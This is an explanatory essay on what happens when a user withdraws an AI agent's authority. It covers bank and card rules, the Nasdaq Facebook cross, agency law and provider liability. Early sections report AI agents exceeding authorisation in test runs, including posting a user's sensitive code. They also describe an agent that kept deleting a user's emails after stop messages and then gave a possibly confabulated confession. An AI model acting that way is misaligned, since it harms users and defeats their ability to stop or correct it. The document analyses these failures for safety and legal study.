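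Withdrawal was the only difference between the systems, so it must explain the results. But Santos-Grueiro built the comparison system to allow every reuse, so the figure of 10 out of 10 doesn't show how often coding agents misuse old permissions, which would depend on how often they try. A small test of four episodes suggests that what an agent can see affects how often it tries. When the agent saw a broad menu of possible actions, including ones it had no permission to take, its blocked attempts rose from 67 to 84, but no unauthorized attempt succeeded.

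Like Khan's gate, PORTICO can enforce a withdrawal only on tools it controls. It also depends on good rules, because it will enforce a permission that is too broad. Its tests handled one request at a time. An action that already has permission and is under way when the withdrawal arrives can still go through unless the system checks again immediately before the effect. Khan's results suggest that this matters, because common frameworks run actions in parallel.

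### The deleted inbox

The OpenClaw agent that deleted hundreds of Summer Yue's emails in February 2026 lost an instruction and then kept going despite several stop messages. These were separate failures, and fixing one would not necessarily have prevented the other.

Yue blamed compaction for the loss of the instruction to wait. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) adds that the same setup had worked for weeks on a smaller test inbox. This fits Yue's explanation, because a small inbox would be less likely to trigger compaction.

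When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. This is only weak evidence against the compaction account, because Yue's question had just restated the instruction, and a model can produce a plausible confession about text that was not in its context when it acted. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026), the agent also promised that it wouldn't happen again. If that promise existed only in the context, later compaction could remove it too.

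The stop messages came after the deletions had begun. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote on X (quoted in Fortune, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware, Yue had to kill the agent's processes on the computer itself. The AI-written summary in the OECD's entry says the agent ignored Yue's commands, which assumes that the commands had reached the model.

If the messages were stuck in a queue, a more obedient model would not have helped, and Yue needed a stop control on the phone that bypassed the model. If the model read them and carried on, its behaviour was at fault. Killing the processes works in either case, unless another service has already accepted the work. Read-only access to the mailbox would have been the safest precaution, because the agent could then have suggested deletions but not made them.

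The incident is good evidence that a stop message can fail during an everyday task, even for someone who works on AI alignment, but it is almost no help in estimating how often this happens. Fortune reports that Yue's post drew close to 10 million views, and Yue's job at Meta was much of the reason. A less prominent user with the same problem might have restored the emails from a backup and told nobody, and people whose agents stopped when told had no reason to post about it.

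### How often agents exceed their authority

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, found that AI agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 test runs. The user's permission stayed the same throughout each run, so the study did not test what happens when a user withdraws it.

Some of Zhang and colleagues' tasks come close to revocation. In one type, an instruction from an earlier exchange has expired but still seems to apply, and the agent could discover from the facts that circumstances have changed. A human agent's authority can end in much the same way under § 3.09 of the Restatement. In another type, as in Yue's case, a large amount of material pushes out an early detail that set the limits of the task. Zhang and colleagues do not give a separate rate for expired instructions, so the 19.2% can't serve as a failure rate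 for revocation.

The researchers built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped. In one task, a user lets an agent consult a forum about a programming error, and the agent posts a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account. The test environment let such actions succeed so that the researchers could measure what agents do when nothing blocks them. They tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three frameworks, for a total of 24 combinations. Rates of overstepping ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall.

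Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. Every task was based on a case in which an agent had already overstepped, and included some pressure to do so again. Most ordinary requests probably have less of that pressure. However, the researchers counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed in advance and limited each run to five minutes, so they would have missed other kinds of overstepping and anything that develops over days.

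Their repeated runs are also a reason not to apply the average to any particular firm. They ran 30 of the tasks three times with each of the 24 combinations. If every run had carried an independent 19.2% chance of overstepping, the share of cases with at least one failure in three runs would have been

1 − (1 − 0.192)³ ≈ 47%

The actual share was 24.3%. The 30 tasks may have been somewhat easier than the rest, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the same agents tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks. If so, a firm's own rate would depend heavily on the tasks it gives its agents.

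Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of runs in which they did not. This may be partly because more cautious agents ask more questions. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and consulted the user, it asked only after its first unauthorised action. If the agent admitted the action, the simulated user told it to stop and finish. This was the study's closest test of a stop command, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how many agents obeyed.

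## How do payment and trading rules treat instructions cancelled too late?

Banks and stock exchanges already use machines to carry out instructions that customers may want to cancel, and the law has rules for cancellations that arrive late. Some rules cover a single instruction, such as one payment, and others cover a person's permission to give instructions at all. The manager in the purchasing example might need both kinds, one to recall the payment for the $12,000 order and the other to stop the bank from accepting further payment instructions from the AI agent.

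### Stopping a check

Under § 4-403 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a customer can order a bank not to pay a check. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Customer's right to stop payment; burden of proof of loss* requires the order to describe the check with reasonable certainty and to reach the bank early enough to give it a reasonable opportunity to act before it commits to paying. A bank can commit by, for example, certifying the check, which means promising to pay it. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 4-303*, a stop order is too late if the bank commits before its reasonable time to act on the order has passed.

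Suppose a bank reasonably needs two hours to get a stop order from a branch to the computer that pays its checks, and a firm delivers the order at 9:00 a.m. If the computer pays the check at 9:30, the bank has done nothing wrong, although it already had the order. If the computer pays the check at 2:00 p.m., the bank has paid improperly, even if a clerk mislaid the order and it never reached the computer. The code doesn't say how many hours are reasonable.

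This is more generous to the recipient than the agency rule in § 3.10 of the Restatement, under which authority ends as soon as the agent has notice. However, the period should arguably shrink as banks automate. Under the official comments, which the D.C. Council reprints, whether a customer has described a check well enough depends on what the bank can identify "under the technology then existing". By the same reasoning, two hours would be hard to defend at a bank whose app can block a check in a second.

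Once the reasonable time has passed, the bank bears the risk. The comments describe stopping payment as a service that depositors are entitled to despite its difficulty and expense, and treat the occasional failure as a cost of banking. A bank that failed to use ordinary care can't escape liability through its contract with the customer. But the customer has to prove a loss. If the firm in the purchasing example owes the supplier $12,000 anyway, a bank that pays despite a stop order has settled a real debt. The bank can then rely on the supplier's rights against the firm, so the firm doesn't end up with both the parts and the money.

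Stopping a check takes less authority than writing one. If a company requires two signatures on its checks, either signer can stop payment alone. A written stop order lapses after six months, and an oral one lapses after 14 days unless the customer confirms it in writing. The bank may then pay the check in good faith as though the customer had never stopped it. In agency law, revocation doesn't lapse with time, so a dismissed buyer doesn't regain authority after six months.

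### Cancelling an electronic payment

Wire transfers come under a different part of the same code, Article 4A. The customer sends the bank a payment order, and the bank usually carries it out by sending its own order to the next bank. Under the New Mexico Statutes' *Section 55-4A-211* (2018), the customer can cancel as long as the bank has a reasonable opportunity to act before it accepts the order. A bank in the middle of the chain accepts by sending its own order. This normally happens soon after the customer's order arrives, so the customer will have very little time to cancel, according to the official comments. Banks also set daily cut-off hours and need not act on a cancellation that arrives later.

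If the customer and the bank have agreed on a security procedure, the cancellation must pass it too, unless the bank agrees to cancel without it. Without this rule, the bank would have to guess whether a message cancelling a verified payment was genuine.

Suppose the AI agent orders the bank to send the supplier $12,000 at 2:00, and the manager's cancellation reaches the bank at 2:03. A reasonable bank needs five minutes to verify a cancellation and stop the payment.

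| When the bank sends the payment on | Is the cancellation effective? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2:02 | No, unless the bank agrees | The bank had already accepted the order |
| 2:05 | No, unless the bank agrees | The bank had only two of the five minutes it needed |
| 2:30 | Yes | The bank had 27 minutes |
| 2:30, after the message failed the security procedure | No, unless the bank agrees | The bank could not verify the cancellation |

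From 2:03 to 2:08, then, the bank has the manager's message and can still send the money without being at fault.

After 2:08 the firm is safe only if the bank has not yet accepted the order. Once the bank has accepted it, the bank may still agree to cancel, but the cancellation works only if the bank also cancels the order it sent to the next bank. According to the comments, it makes no sense to cancel one order and leave the later ones in place. Withdrawing an AI agent's permission while its sub-agents keep working raises the same difficulty.

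Once the supplier's bank has accepted the payment, it can be cancelled, even by agreement, only if it was unauthorised or if the sender mistakenly paid twice, paid the wrong person or paid too much. A sender who has simply changed its mind cannot cancel. An AI agent that repeats a payment after a false timeout might produce a duplicate that qualifies. But if the agent also repeated the order for parts, the firm may owe for both lots, and the supplier could then have a right to keep both payments.

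The sender of a wire transfer bears the cost of cancelling it late. A bank that agrees to attempt the cancellation can recover its losses and expenses, including attorney's fees, even if the attempt fails. The policy for checks is nearly the reverse, and banks absorb the loss when they occasionally fail to stop a payment. The difference makes some sense, because a bank that has sent a wire onward usually owes the next bank the money before it can act on a cancellation.

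### When the customer dies

Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 4-405*, a customer's death revokes a bank's authority to pay the customer's checks only once the bank knows of the death and has had a reasonable opportunity to act. Even with that knowledge, the bank may, for ten days after the date of death, keep paying checks that the customer drew on or before that date.

Suppose a customer writes a check on June 1 and dies on June 3, and the bank learns of the death on June 5. The bank may still pay the check until June 13, ten days after the death. If the customer's daughter claims an interest in the account and orders the bank to stop payment on June 7, the ten-day permission no longer protects the bank. If the bank doesn't learn of the death until June 20, it keeps its authority to pay until then and for the short time it needs to act. The ten-day permission has already expired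 by June 20, so it gives the bank no extra time.

The purpose is probably to spare people who hold ordinary checks from claiming against the estate. The permission doesn't cover checks drawn after the death, so it would not help with payments that an AI agent started later. Article 4A protects a bank that carries out a payment order without knowing of the sender's death, but has no ten-day period. Under the contract rule, an offer ends when the person who made it dies, even if nobody has heard of the death. The comments to Article 4A criticise that rule as out of harmony with modern law. The common law changed similarly after *Blades v Free*.

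### Giving someone else access to an account

Regulation E, a rule published by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), deals with permission to use an account. It covers electronic transfers from accounts that individuals hold mainly for personal or household purposes. It would not protect the purchasing firm, but it would apply to someone who gives a shopping assistant a debit card number.

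CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and that gives the consumer no benefit. Section 1005.2(m)(1) excludes transfers by someone the consumer gave the card or code to, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. According to the official comment, a consumer who lets a family member or co-worker make transfers is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority given, until the consumer notifies the bank.

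Suppose a woman lends her brother her debit card. At 9:00 on Monday she tells him to stop using it. He spends $600 at 9:10, she tells the bank at 10:00, and he spends another $200 at 10:05. Between the siblings, his authority ended at 9:00, but she is liable to the bank for the $600 because she hadn't yet told it. She isn't liable for the $200, as long as she got no benefit from it.

She would have been better off if a thief had taken the card, because the limits on a consumer's losses from theft don't apply to the brother's $600. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, explains that a consumer who reports a stolen card within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. The limit rises to $500 for later reports, and there is no limit for transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement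 showing the first theft.

As Benton describes the regulation, a consumer gives notice by taking reasonable steps to inform the bank, whether or not any particular employee receives the information, and written notice takes effect on mailing. This rule comes from the section on liability for unauthorised transfers, but it would be odd to use a different one for withdrawing permission. If the rule does cover withdrawal, a letter that the woman mailed at 10:00 would protect her from the purchase at 10:05, even though the bank could not have acted on it in time.

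### Is an AI agent a person with access?

Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised only if a "person other than the consumer" initiated it, and it defines a "person" as a natural person or an organisation. An AI agent is neither, so if nobody else initiated the transfer, it was never unauthorised. A consumer therefore couldn't get a refund by arguing that § 1005.2(m)(1) doesn't apply because the agent isn't a person. The consumer would have no protection even after telling the bank to accept no more transfers from the agent.

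Treating the provider as the person makes more sense. A company fits the definition, and a consumer who types a card number into the company's app has furnished it with a means of access. On that reading, the consumer is liable for the AI agent's purchases until the bank is told that they are no longer authorised. The official comment's examples are a family member and a co-worker, but nothing in the wording excludes software companies.

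This reading leaves some hard cases. A consumer who runs an AI agent on a home computer may not have given the card number to any company, so a court would probably treat the purchases as the consumer's own. If a provider's agent finds the card number in an old email and uses it without being asked, the consumer has a good argument that nobody furnished it.

Lawyers disagree about how much of this is unsettled. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* treats the position between user and bank as largely settled: someone who gives credentials to a third party, "human or AI", is responsible for the results unless the bank has notice of a revocation or has breached its own security procedures. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, looks at the problem from the bank's side and is less certain. Lande asks whether an AI agent that buys 260 chicken nuggets has in effect stolen the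 card, and whether the consumer handed over the card number because of fraud.

The official comment supports Goodwin on the nuggets because it covers cases where permission is exceeded. The fraud argument would need some deception, so it might work against a provider that lied about its software, but a malfunction alone should not be enough.

Lande's point about benefit may matter more after a revocation. A thief's purchases normally go to the thief, but a shopping agent usually has the goods delivered to its user. If a consumer tells the bank at noon to accept nothing more from the agent, but the agent orders a coffee machine at 12:05 and it arrives the next day, the bank could say that the consumer benefited. The consumer would be wise to send the machine back unopened. Counting an unwanted delivery as a benefit would be harsh, but the regulation doesn't define "benefit", and a bank has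 little reason to read it narrowly.

### Credit cards that are still in circulation

The Truth in Lending Act limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. Use is unauthorized only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. In a corporate-card case that FindLaw reproduces, both sides agreed that an employee had neither actual nor implied authority, so the company's protection depended only on whether the employee had apparent authority. Because apparent authority can outlast a revocation, the limit may not cover charges made after a cardholder withdraws permission.

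In the Supreme Court of Utah case *Walker Bank & Trust Co. v. Jones* (1983), Betty Jones wrote to her bank in November 1977 that she would no longer pay for her husband's charges. The bank revoked the accounts at once and asked for the cards back, but both spouses kept using them until March, when the balance was $2,685.70. The court heard a second case with it, in which Gloria Harlan had also written to the bank about her estranged husband's card. She said she couldn't return her own card because the bank's machine had destroyed it, but she returned it about three months later.

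The court held both women liable by three votes to two. The husbands' cards carried their own names and signatures, which led merchants to believe that the men could use the accounts. The majority therefore found that the husbands had apparent authority, so the federal limit did not apply. It also read the card agreements as making the women liable until they returned the cards. It thought cardholders should be responsible for an "errant spouse" because they could always return the cards and close the account.

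Justice Durham, dissenting, replied that a merchant's belief should not decide a claim by the bank, which knew that the authority had ended. This seems the better account of apparent authority, since nobody can reasonably rely on an appearance they know to be false. The bank could also refuse the charges, warn merchants and move the account to a new number, while a wife might not know where her husband was. Durham cited a 1980 Federal Trade Commission order requiring Shell Oil to stop holding cardholders liable for a former user's charges once the cardholders had notified the company.

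Jones had kept charging to the account herself, which made her an unsympathetic defendant. But the majority did not limit its ruling to cardholders who did so, and its reasoning would also cover a cardholder who had stopped using the account and could not find the other card.

The current official comments are closer to the dissent. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12*, a cardholder who lets someone else use a card is liable when that person exceeds their permission, unless the cardholder has notified the creditor that the person may no longer use it. Another comment still leaves apparent authority to state law, so a bank could try to revive the majority's argument. But it would have to explain why the rule provides for notification if the card's existence makes that notification ineffective.

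The Utah rule would also work badly for AI agents. A husband can hand back a plastic card, but only the issuer can disable every copy of a stored card number or an access token. The majority relied on the names and signatures on the cards, but an online shop that receives only a card number sees neither.

Under another comment, if someone without authority orders goods over the internet using only the details printed on a card, the issuer can't charge the cardholder even the $50, because it has provided no way to identify the user. A cardholder who has told the issuer to accept nothing more from an AI agent could rely on this, but would still have to show that the agent's authority, including any apparent authority, had ended.

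The limits on liability also apply to business cards, so the purchasing firm could use them. However, an issuer can agree on higher liability with a business that provides ten or more cards to employees. Individuals also have a right to dispute purchases that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin expects merchants to bear most of the losses from such disputes in practice.

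### Withdrawing permission from a payment agent

Newer payment systems let an AI agent complete a purchase without sending its user to the shop's website. OpenAI, for example, developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol with the payments company Stripe so that people could buy things inside ChatGPT, according to a description quoted by Lande. The card networks have begun to regulate such purchases. Goodwin reports that Visa requires a provider to register with it, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match the user's permission, and keep records of each transaction.

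These requirements concern proof of what the user allowed at the start. Goodwin addresses withdrawal in its own advice to providers and merchants, which is to let users easily narrow or cancel an agent's authority and to have the system reflect the change "before the next transaction executes". That is stricter than giving a bank a reasonable opportunity to act, because a provider would fail Goodwin's standard by making one more purchase a second after the user's message.

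Even a provider that follows this advice may leave its user exposed to losses. Suppose a user presses "remove payment permission" in the provider's app at noon, and a stray sub-agent spends $300 from the user's debit account at 12:10. The user has told the provider, but § 1005.2(m)(1) requires notice to the bank. The provider could solve this by automatically telling the bank that the user has withdrawn permission. According to Benton, a third party can validly notify the bank for a consumer, although the bank may ask for documents showing that the third party is acting for the consumer. Goodwin adds that complying with the network rules will not stop users from suing a provider whose agent exceeded its authority.

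### The Facebook flotation

When Facebook first sold shares to the public, on May 18, 2012, the Nasdaq stock exchange let investors cancel orders until the last moment before trading began. Nasdaq set the opening price in an auction called the cross, which normally took one or two milliseconds to calculate. According to a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order quoted by Courthouse News, if a cancellation arrived during the calculation, a check found that the list of orders had changed, and the system calculated again. Each new calculation included only the first cancellation from the previous round and any orders that had arrived before it. If cancellations kept coming, the system could recalculate indefinitely.

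Nasdaq had tested the system with up to 40,000 orders but received more than 496,000 on the day. According to its compensation filing, *Form 19b-4* (2012), Nasdaq tried to complete the cross at about 11:05 a.m. and succeeded only at 11:30. The law firm Seward & Kissel recounts that engineers ended the loop by switching to a duplicate system without the check. Officials allegedly understood that this would wrongly include orders that investors had cancelled during the calculation. They decided that Nasdaq would take the other side of the mismatched trades, and did not discuss the alternative of telling investors that their cancellations had failed.

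While stuck in the loop, the program that calculated the cross also fell 19 minutes behind the incoming orders. The SEC (2013) found that the cross included only orders and cancellations received up to 11:11. It left out more than 38,000 orders, about 30,000 of which remained stuck for over two hours. As a result, Nasdaq owed more than three million shares it did not have. It later bought them at a profit of about $10.8 million, which broke its own rules, and paid a $10 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

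An investor's loss from a late cancellation depended on when Nasdaq received it. Nasdaq maintained that it had handled cancellations received between 11:11 and 11:30 a.m. without incident. This is consistent with the SEC's account if Nasdaq released those investors from their trades and took the other side itself. Investors who tried to cancel after 11:30 were worse off. Their orders had already been filled in the cross, but Nasdaq did not send confirmations until 1:50 p.m., so for more than two hours they could not tell whether they could still cancel.

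Nasdaq's rules put losses from such failures on the member firms that entered the orders, and normally capped its own payments at the larger of $500,000 a month and whatever its insurance paid. It offered up to $62 million instead. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of a Proposed Rule Change to Amend Rule 4626* (2013) sets out the terms. Some buyers with a price limit above $42 had asked to cancel before 1:50, and their brokers had allowed it. They qualified for the difference between the $42 opening price and a benchmark of $40.527, or a smaller actual loss, less 30%. For 1,000 shares, the most that a firm could claim was

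1,000 × ($42.00 − $40.527) × 0.7 = $1,031.10

Firms that accepted the money had to give up all other claims against Nasdaq over the cross. UBS, one of the firms that objected to this condition, said it lost more than $350 million, over five times the whole fund. Ordinary investors had no direct claim on the fund and depended on their brokers to pass the money on, although Nasdaq gave priority to claims for money that firms had paid or promised to customers.

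The SEC approved the plan because it offered more than the existing rule. The SEC did not decide that the exchange's customers should bear the rest of the loss, and its approval did not affect pending lawsuits. The episode shows how an exchange could use its own rules to limit what it owed for a failure it had caused, but sets no general standard for late cancellations.

### Where the rules agree and conflict

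In each of these systems, customers protect themselves by telling the institution that carries out the instruction. It isn't enough for a bank customer to tell the person or software that has been using the account.

| Rule | When the customer's message takes effect | Who bears a loss before then |
|---|---|---|
| Checks, § 4-403 | After the bank receives it and has a reasonable opportunity to act | The customer |
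| Payment orders, § 4A-211 | The same, if the bank has verified it and not yet accepted the order | The sender |
| Regulation E | When the consumer takes reasonable steps to tell the bank | The consumer |
| Regulation Z comments | When the cardholder notifies the issuer | The cardholder |
| *Walker Bank* | When the cardholder returns the cards | The cardholder |
| Nasdaq's rules in 2012 | If the exchange receives it before the cross | The member firm, apart from limited payments by Nasdaq |

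Except after a death or a finding of incapacity, the rules depend on what the customer sent or the institution received. Under all of them, it doesn't matter whether a particular employee or program had read the message. The rules for checks and wires give the institution time to act on the message, but Regulation E does not.

How much a consumer loses on a late purchase can therefore depend on how the AI agent paid, which the consumer might not know. Suppose a consumer mails the bank a letter at 12:05, withdrawing the agent's permission and cancelling any payments in progress, and the agent's $300 payment goes through at 12:10. The consumer is probably protected if the agent used a debit card, because the letter counts as notice from the time it is mailed, but is not protected if the agent used a wire transfer, because the bank hasn't received the letter yet.

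## Who bears the loss from acts in the gap?

In the purchasing example, the firm will probably have to pay the supplier, but it may not have to bear the loss. A firm that pays for an order its human buyer should not have placed can sometimes recover the money from the buyer. A supplier that cannot hold the firm to the order can sometimes sue the buyer instead. An AI agent has no money, so when it places the order, both claims fail unless someone else is liable for its acts.

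### Four combinations of notice

With a human buyer, who bears the loss depends mostly on whether the buyer and the supplier each had notice of the revocation. The table applies the American Law Institute's Restatement to a buyer whom the firm had introduced to the supplier.

| Who had notice | Does the contract bind the firm? | Can the firm recover from the buyer? | Can the supplier recover from the buyer? |
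|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Yes, through actual authority | No | No, but the firm must pay it |
| Only the buyer | Yes, through apparent authority | Yes, for its net loss | No, but the firm must pay it |
| Only the supplier | Unsettled, but probably not | No | Perhaps, if it had notice without actual knowledge |
| Both | No | Yes, but it will seldom have lost much | Only if it had notice without actual knowledge |

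Higgins gives an example in *The Effect of Insanity on Agency Transactions* in which only the agent has notice of the revocation. A collector asks a friend to bid up to £75 for a Sheraton table at an auction in Hobart, and tells the auctioneers. The day before the sale, the friend gets a letter withdrawing the instructions because the collector has found a similar table for £50. The friend buys the table anyway, for £40, thinking the collector will be pleased. The collector has to pay because nobody told the auctioneers about the withdrawal, but has a claim against the friend.

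Higgins would reduce that claim by any benefit the collector received. If the table is worth £60, the collector has lost nothing. Likewise, a firm that has to pay $12,000 for unwanted parts but can resell them for $9,000 has lost $3,000.

The hardest case arises when only the supplier has notice. Suppose the firm tells the supplier at nine that it wants no more parts but forgets to tell its buying agent, who orders some at ten. Read literally, § 3.10 of the Restatement binds the firm, because a revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice. The sections on death and incapacity add that termination also takes effect against an outsider who has notice, but § 3.10 does not. Still, the supplier can hardly assume that the firm wants the parts ordered at ten. Under Montana's code, an agency ends for each person who has notice, so the firm would not be bound. A court applying the Restatement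 would probably try to reach the same result.

### When the principal must repay the agent

Section 8.09 gives the firm its claim against a disobedient buyer. A buyer must stay within actual authority and obey the firm's lawful instructions, so placing an order after notice of a "stop buying" message breaches both duties.

Section 8.14, which the Supreme Court of Mississippi quotes in full in *General American Life Insurance Company v. Stephen McCraw* (2007), covers claims by the agent against the principal. Unless the two have agreed otherwise, the principal must indemnify (reimburse) the agent for a payment within the agent's actual authority. The same goes for a payment that benefited the principal, unless the agent was meddling, and for a loss that the principal should fairly bear.

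Suppose a firm's buyer pays a $500 deposit out of his own pocket while the letter revoking his authority is still in the post. He still has authority, so the firm must repay him. If the letter was already at his office, unopened, he may have lost his authority without knowing it. He then has to show that the deposit benefited the firm or that fairness puts the loss on it. An honest buyer could lose the $500, because a principal owes nothing for losses from unauthorised action that did not benefit it, according to an official comment that the Mississippi court quotes.

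*McCraw* also suggests that claims based on fairness are hard to predict. A customer sued an insurance company and the agent who sold her the policy, and the company refused to defend the agent. The court left it to a jury to decide whether, in fairness, the company should bear his legal costs, which he put at $44,156.95. It did not let him keep a jury's award for emotional distress, and it did not restore the $1 million in punitive damages that the trial judge had struck out.

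### When an innocent agent pays the outsider

Under § 6.10, a person who claims to make a contract for a principal gives the outsider an implied warranty of authority, which is a promise that the agent has the power to bind the principal. If the agent lacks that power, the agent is liable for the outsider's loss, even if the agent acted honestly and carefully. Ham's *Breach of Warranty of Authority* explains that the agent is not liable if the principal later ratifies the contract, if the agent gave notice that there was no warranty, or if the outsider knew that the agent lacked actual authority. An outsider who should have known but didn't can still sue.

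An agent doesn't breach the warranty of authority if apparent authority binds the principal, so a regular supplier will rarely need the warranty. It matters more to a shop that had never heard of the firm. Suppose the firm's buyer orders $12,000 worth of goods from such a shop before opening the dismissal letter waiting at the office. The firm may owe nothing, but the buyer could owe the shop its lost profit, say $3,000, plus the cost of any failed lawsuit against the firm. If the firm was insolvent, the shop would not have made that profit anyway, and Ham notes that it may recover only its out-of-pocket losses.

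The warranty began in England with *Collen v Wright* (1857). Reynolds recounts in *Breach of Warranty of Authority in Modern Times* that a land agent had signed a farm lease for someone who had not authorised it, and the court made the agent pay without asking whether he had been careless. An Australian judge later called the decision a "curious island", because for a long time afterwards English law generally allowed people to recover a financial loss caused by a false statement only if there was fraud. American courts adopted the warranty too. *Sullivan v. Mancini*, which CounselStack reproduces, quotes the rule that an outsider may sue an honest agent on the warranty, and may sue for deceit an agent who knew or ought to have known that he lacked authority.

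*Yonge v Toynbee* applied the warranty to agents whose authority had ended without their knowledge. The solicitors had accepted the claim form, entered an appearance and filed a defence for a client who was by then insane. A court official and then a judge refused to make them pay the other side's costs. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision, though one of its three judges agreed only "reluctantly, and not without doubt".

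The usual argument for strict liability is that whether an agent has authority is "peculiarly within the agent's knowledge", whereas an outsider can check for itself whether the principal is reliable. This argument appears in the Court of Appeal's *Knight Frank LLP v Aston Du Haney* (2011), which quotes a leading textbook. It is persuasive for the land agent in *Collen v Wright*, who could have asked whether the landowner agreed to the lease. It is much weaker for Toynbee's solicitors, who did not know of his illness, or for any agent that has not yet read its revocation.

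Higgins makes a different criticism, that the judges confused an agent's permission to act with the power to bind the principal. Toynbee's insanity might have ended the permission and left the power intact, as in *Drew v Nunn*, where the husband had to pay for his wife's purchases. Higgins would therefore confine *Yonge* to lawsuits. A person of unsound mind could not conduct a case without a court-appointed guardian, so no solicitor could conduct one for him. Reynolds adds that the rule in *Yonge* is hard to reconcile with the principle that professionals are liable only for negligence, and asks whether the law should keep it.

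English courts have so far kept the strict rule. 33 Bedford Row's *Solicitor issuing claim without authority (Collatory Case)* quotes a 2005 judgment that still bases such costs orders on *Yonge*, and *Knight Frank* restates the rule. But the court in *Knight Frank* refused to extend it to a man who had commissioned a property appraisal for a company and got the company's name slightly wrong. He did not owe the surveyors their £70,500, because he had warranted only that he was acting for the company, not that he had its name exactly right.

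The solicitors would probably have won under the Restatement, because a client's incapacity ends an agent's authority only when the agent has notice of it, and Ham notes that the warranty doesn't cover the principal's capacity. Innocent American agents are mainly at risk when they have received a notification but not read it. That should be uncommon for human buyers, but it could happen to an AI agent whenever a message is waiting in its queue.

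### Claims against the provider

Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* notes that American courts have not squarely decided how agency law applies to AI agents. If the buyer is software instead of a person, every "yes" in the table's columns about recovering from the buyer is worthless unless the provider takes the buyer's place.

If the provider is the firm's legal agent, it takes the buyer's place. It owes the firm the duty to act within its authority (§ 8.09) and gives suppliers the implied warranty of authority (§ 6.10). Otherwise, to recover from the provider, the firm needs a claim under their contract, a negligence claim or a product defect claim.

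The contract between a firm and its AI agent's provider will usually survive the revocation of the agent's authority. Inner Temple Library's *Blankley v Central Manchester and Manchester Children's University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2014) reports an English ruling that a client's incapacity ended the solicitor's actual authority but did not automatically end the contract between them. By the same reasoning, a firm that withdraws its agent's permission to buy still owes the subscription fee, and the provider must still keep any promises it made about stop requests.

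Providers typically supply AI agents "as is" and disclaim responsibility for their accuracy and reliability, according to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026). Many tell customers not to rely on the software's output, which for an agent includes its actions. The contracts commonly exclude liability for lost profits, lost data and indirect losses, and cap total liability at the fees the customer has paid. A firm that has paid $1,200 and lost $3,000 on unwanted parts could recover at most $1,200, and nothing if the disclaimer covers the order. Clifford Chance advises businesses on these contracts but gives no count of them, so this is a practitioner's impression, though the terms it describes are ordinary for software.

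Clifford Chance thinks large buyers may be able to negotiate higher caps and wider indemnities. The law firm FBT Gibbons suggests that some platforms may accept liability for their agents' errors, up to a limit, to win users' trust. By contrast, ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves the customer to bear an AI agent's losses. For revocation, the most useful term would set a deadline for a stop request to take effect and make the provider pay for anything the AI agent buys after that deadline.

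A negligence claim would rest on how the provider designed the stop controls. If a framework reports a cancellation but a thread still sends the order, as in Khan's tests, the firm has a good argument that the provider should have warned it or used a gate. The provider can reply that the manager typed a message instead of using the available stop button. The larger obstacle is that American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss, particularly when the parties have a contract that covers the risk. A liability cap may also apply to negligence, though many courts will not enforce one against gross negligence. A provider that knew its stop button did not work but told customers it did would be in a much weaker position.

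### The revised European product rules

Product liability lets an injured person claim against a manufacturer without proving carelessness. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives December 9, 2026 as the deadline for putting it into national law. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the directive's thirteenth recital treats developers of software, including AI systems, as manufacturers. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) lists software as a service among the products covered, but not free and open-source software developed or supplied non-commercially.

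The purchasing firm cannot claim under the directive. According to the European Parliament's summary, only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damaged property, and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. If a consumer's AI agent keeps acting after a stop command, the consumer cannot claim for $300 it spends, because that loss is purely financial, but probably can claim for family photographs it deletes, if the product was defective.

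As the European Parliament summarises the test, a product is defective if it is less safe than people may rightly expect or than the law requires. Software that shows a task as cancelled and then deletes files seems likely to meet that definition. It would be harder to call an AI agent defective for finishing a single deletion already under way when the user typed "stop", especially if the instructions explained that the agent reads new messages only after completing its current step. National courts have yet to decide either question under the new rules.

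ActuIA adds that the directive applies to a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand. A retailer that puts its name on another company's purchasing software could not defend itself by saying someone else wrote the part that ignored the stop command.

Lawmakers disagree about whether Europe needs more than this. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI, but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and how hard it is to divide responsibility among the companies behind an AI system. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that the parliament was split over bringing such rules back.

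### Harm to people who made no contract

Apparent authority does nothing for a stranger whose files an AI agent deletes, because the stranger never relied on anyone's authority.

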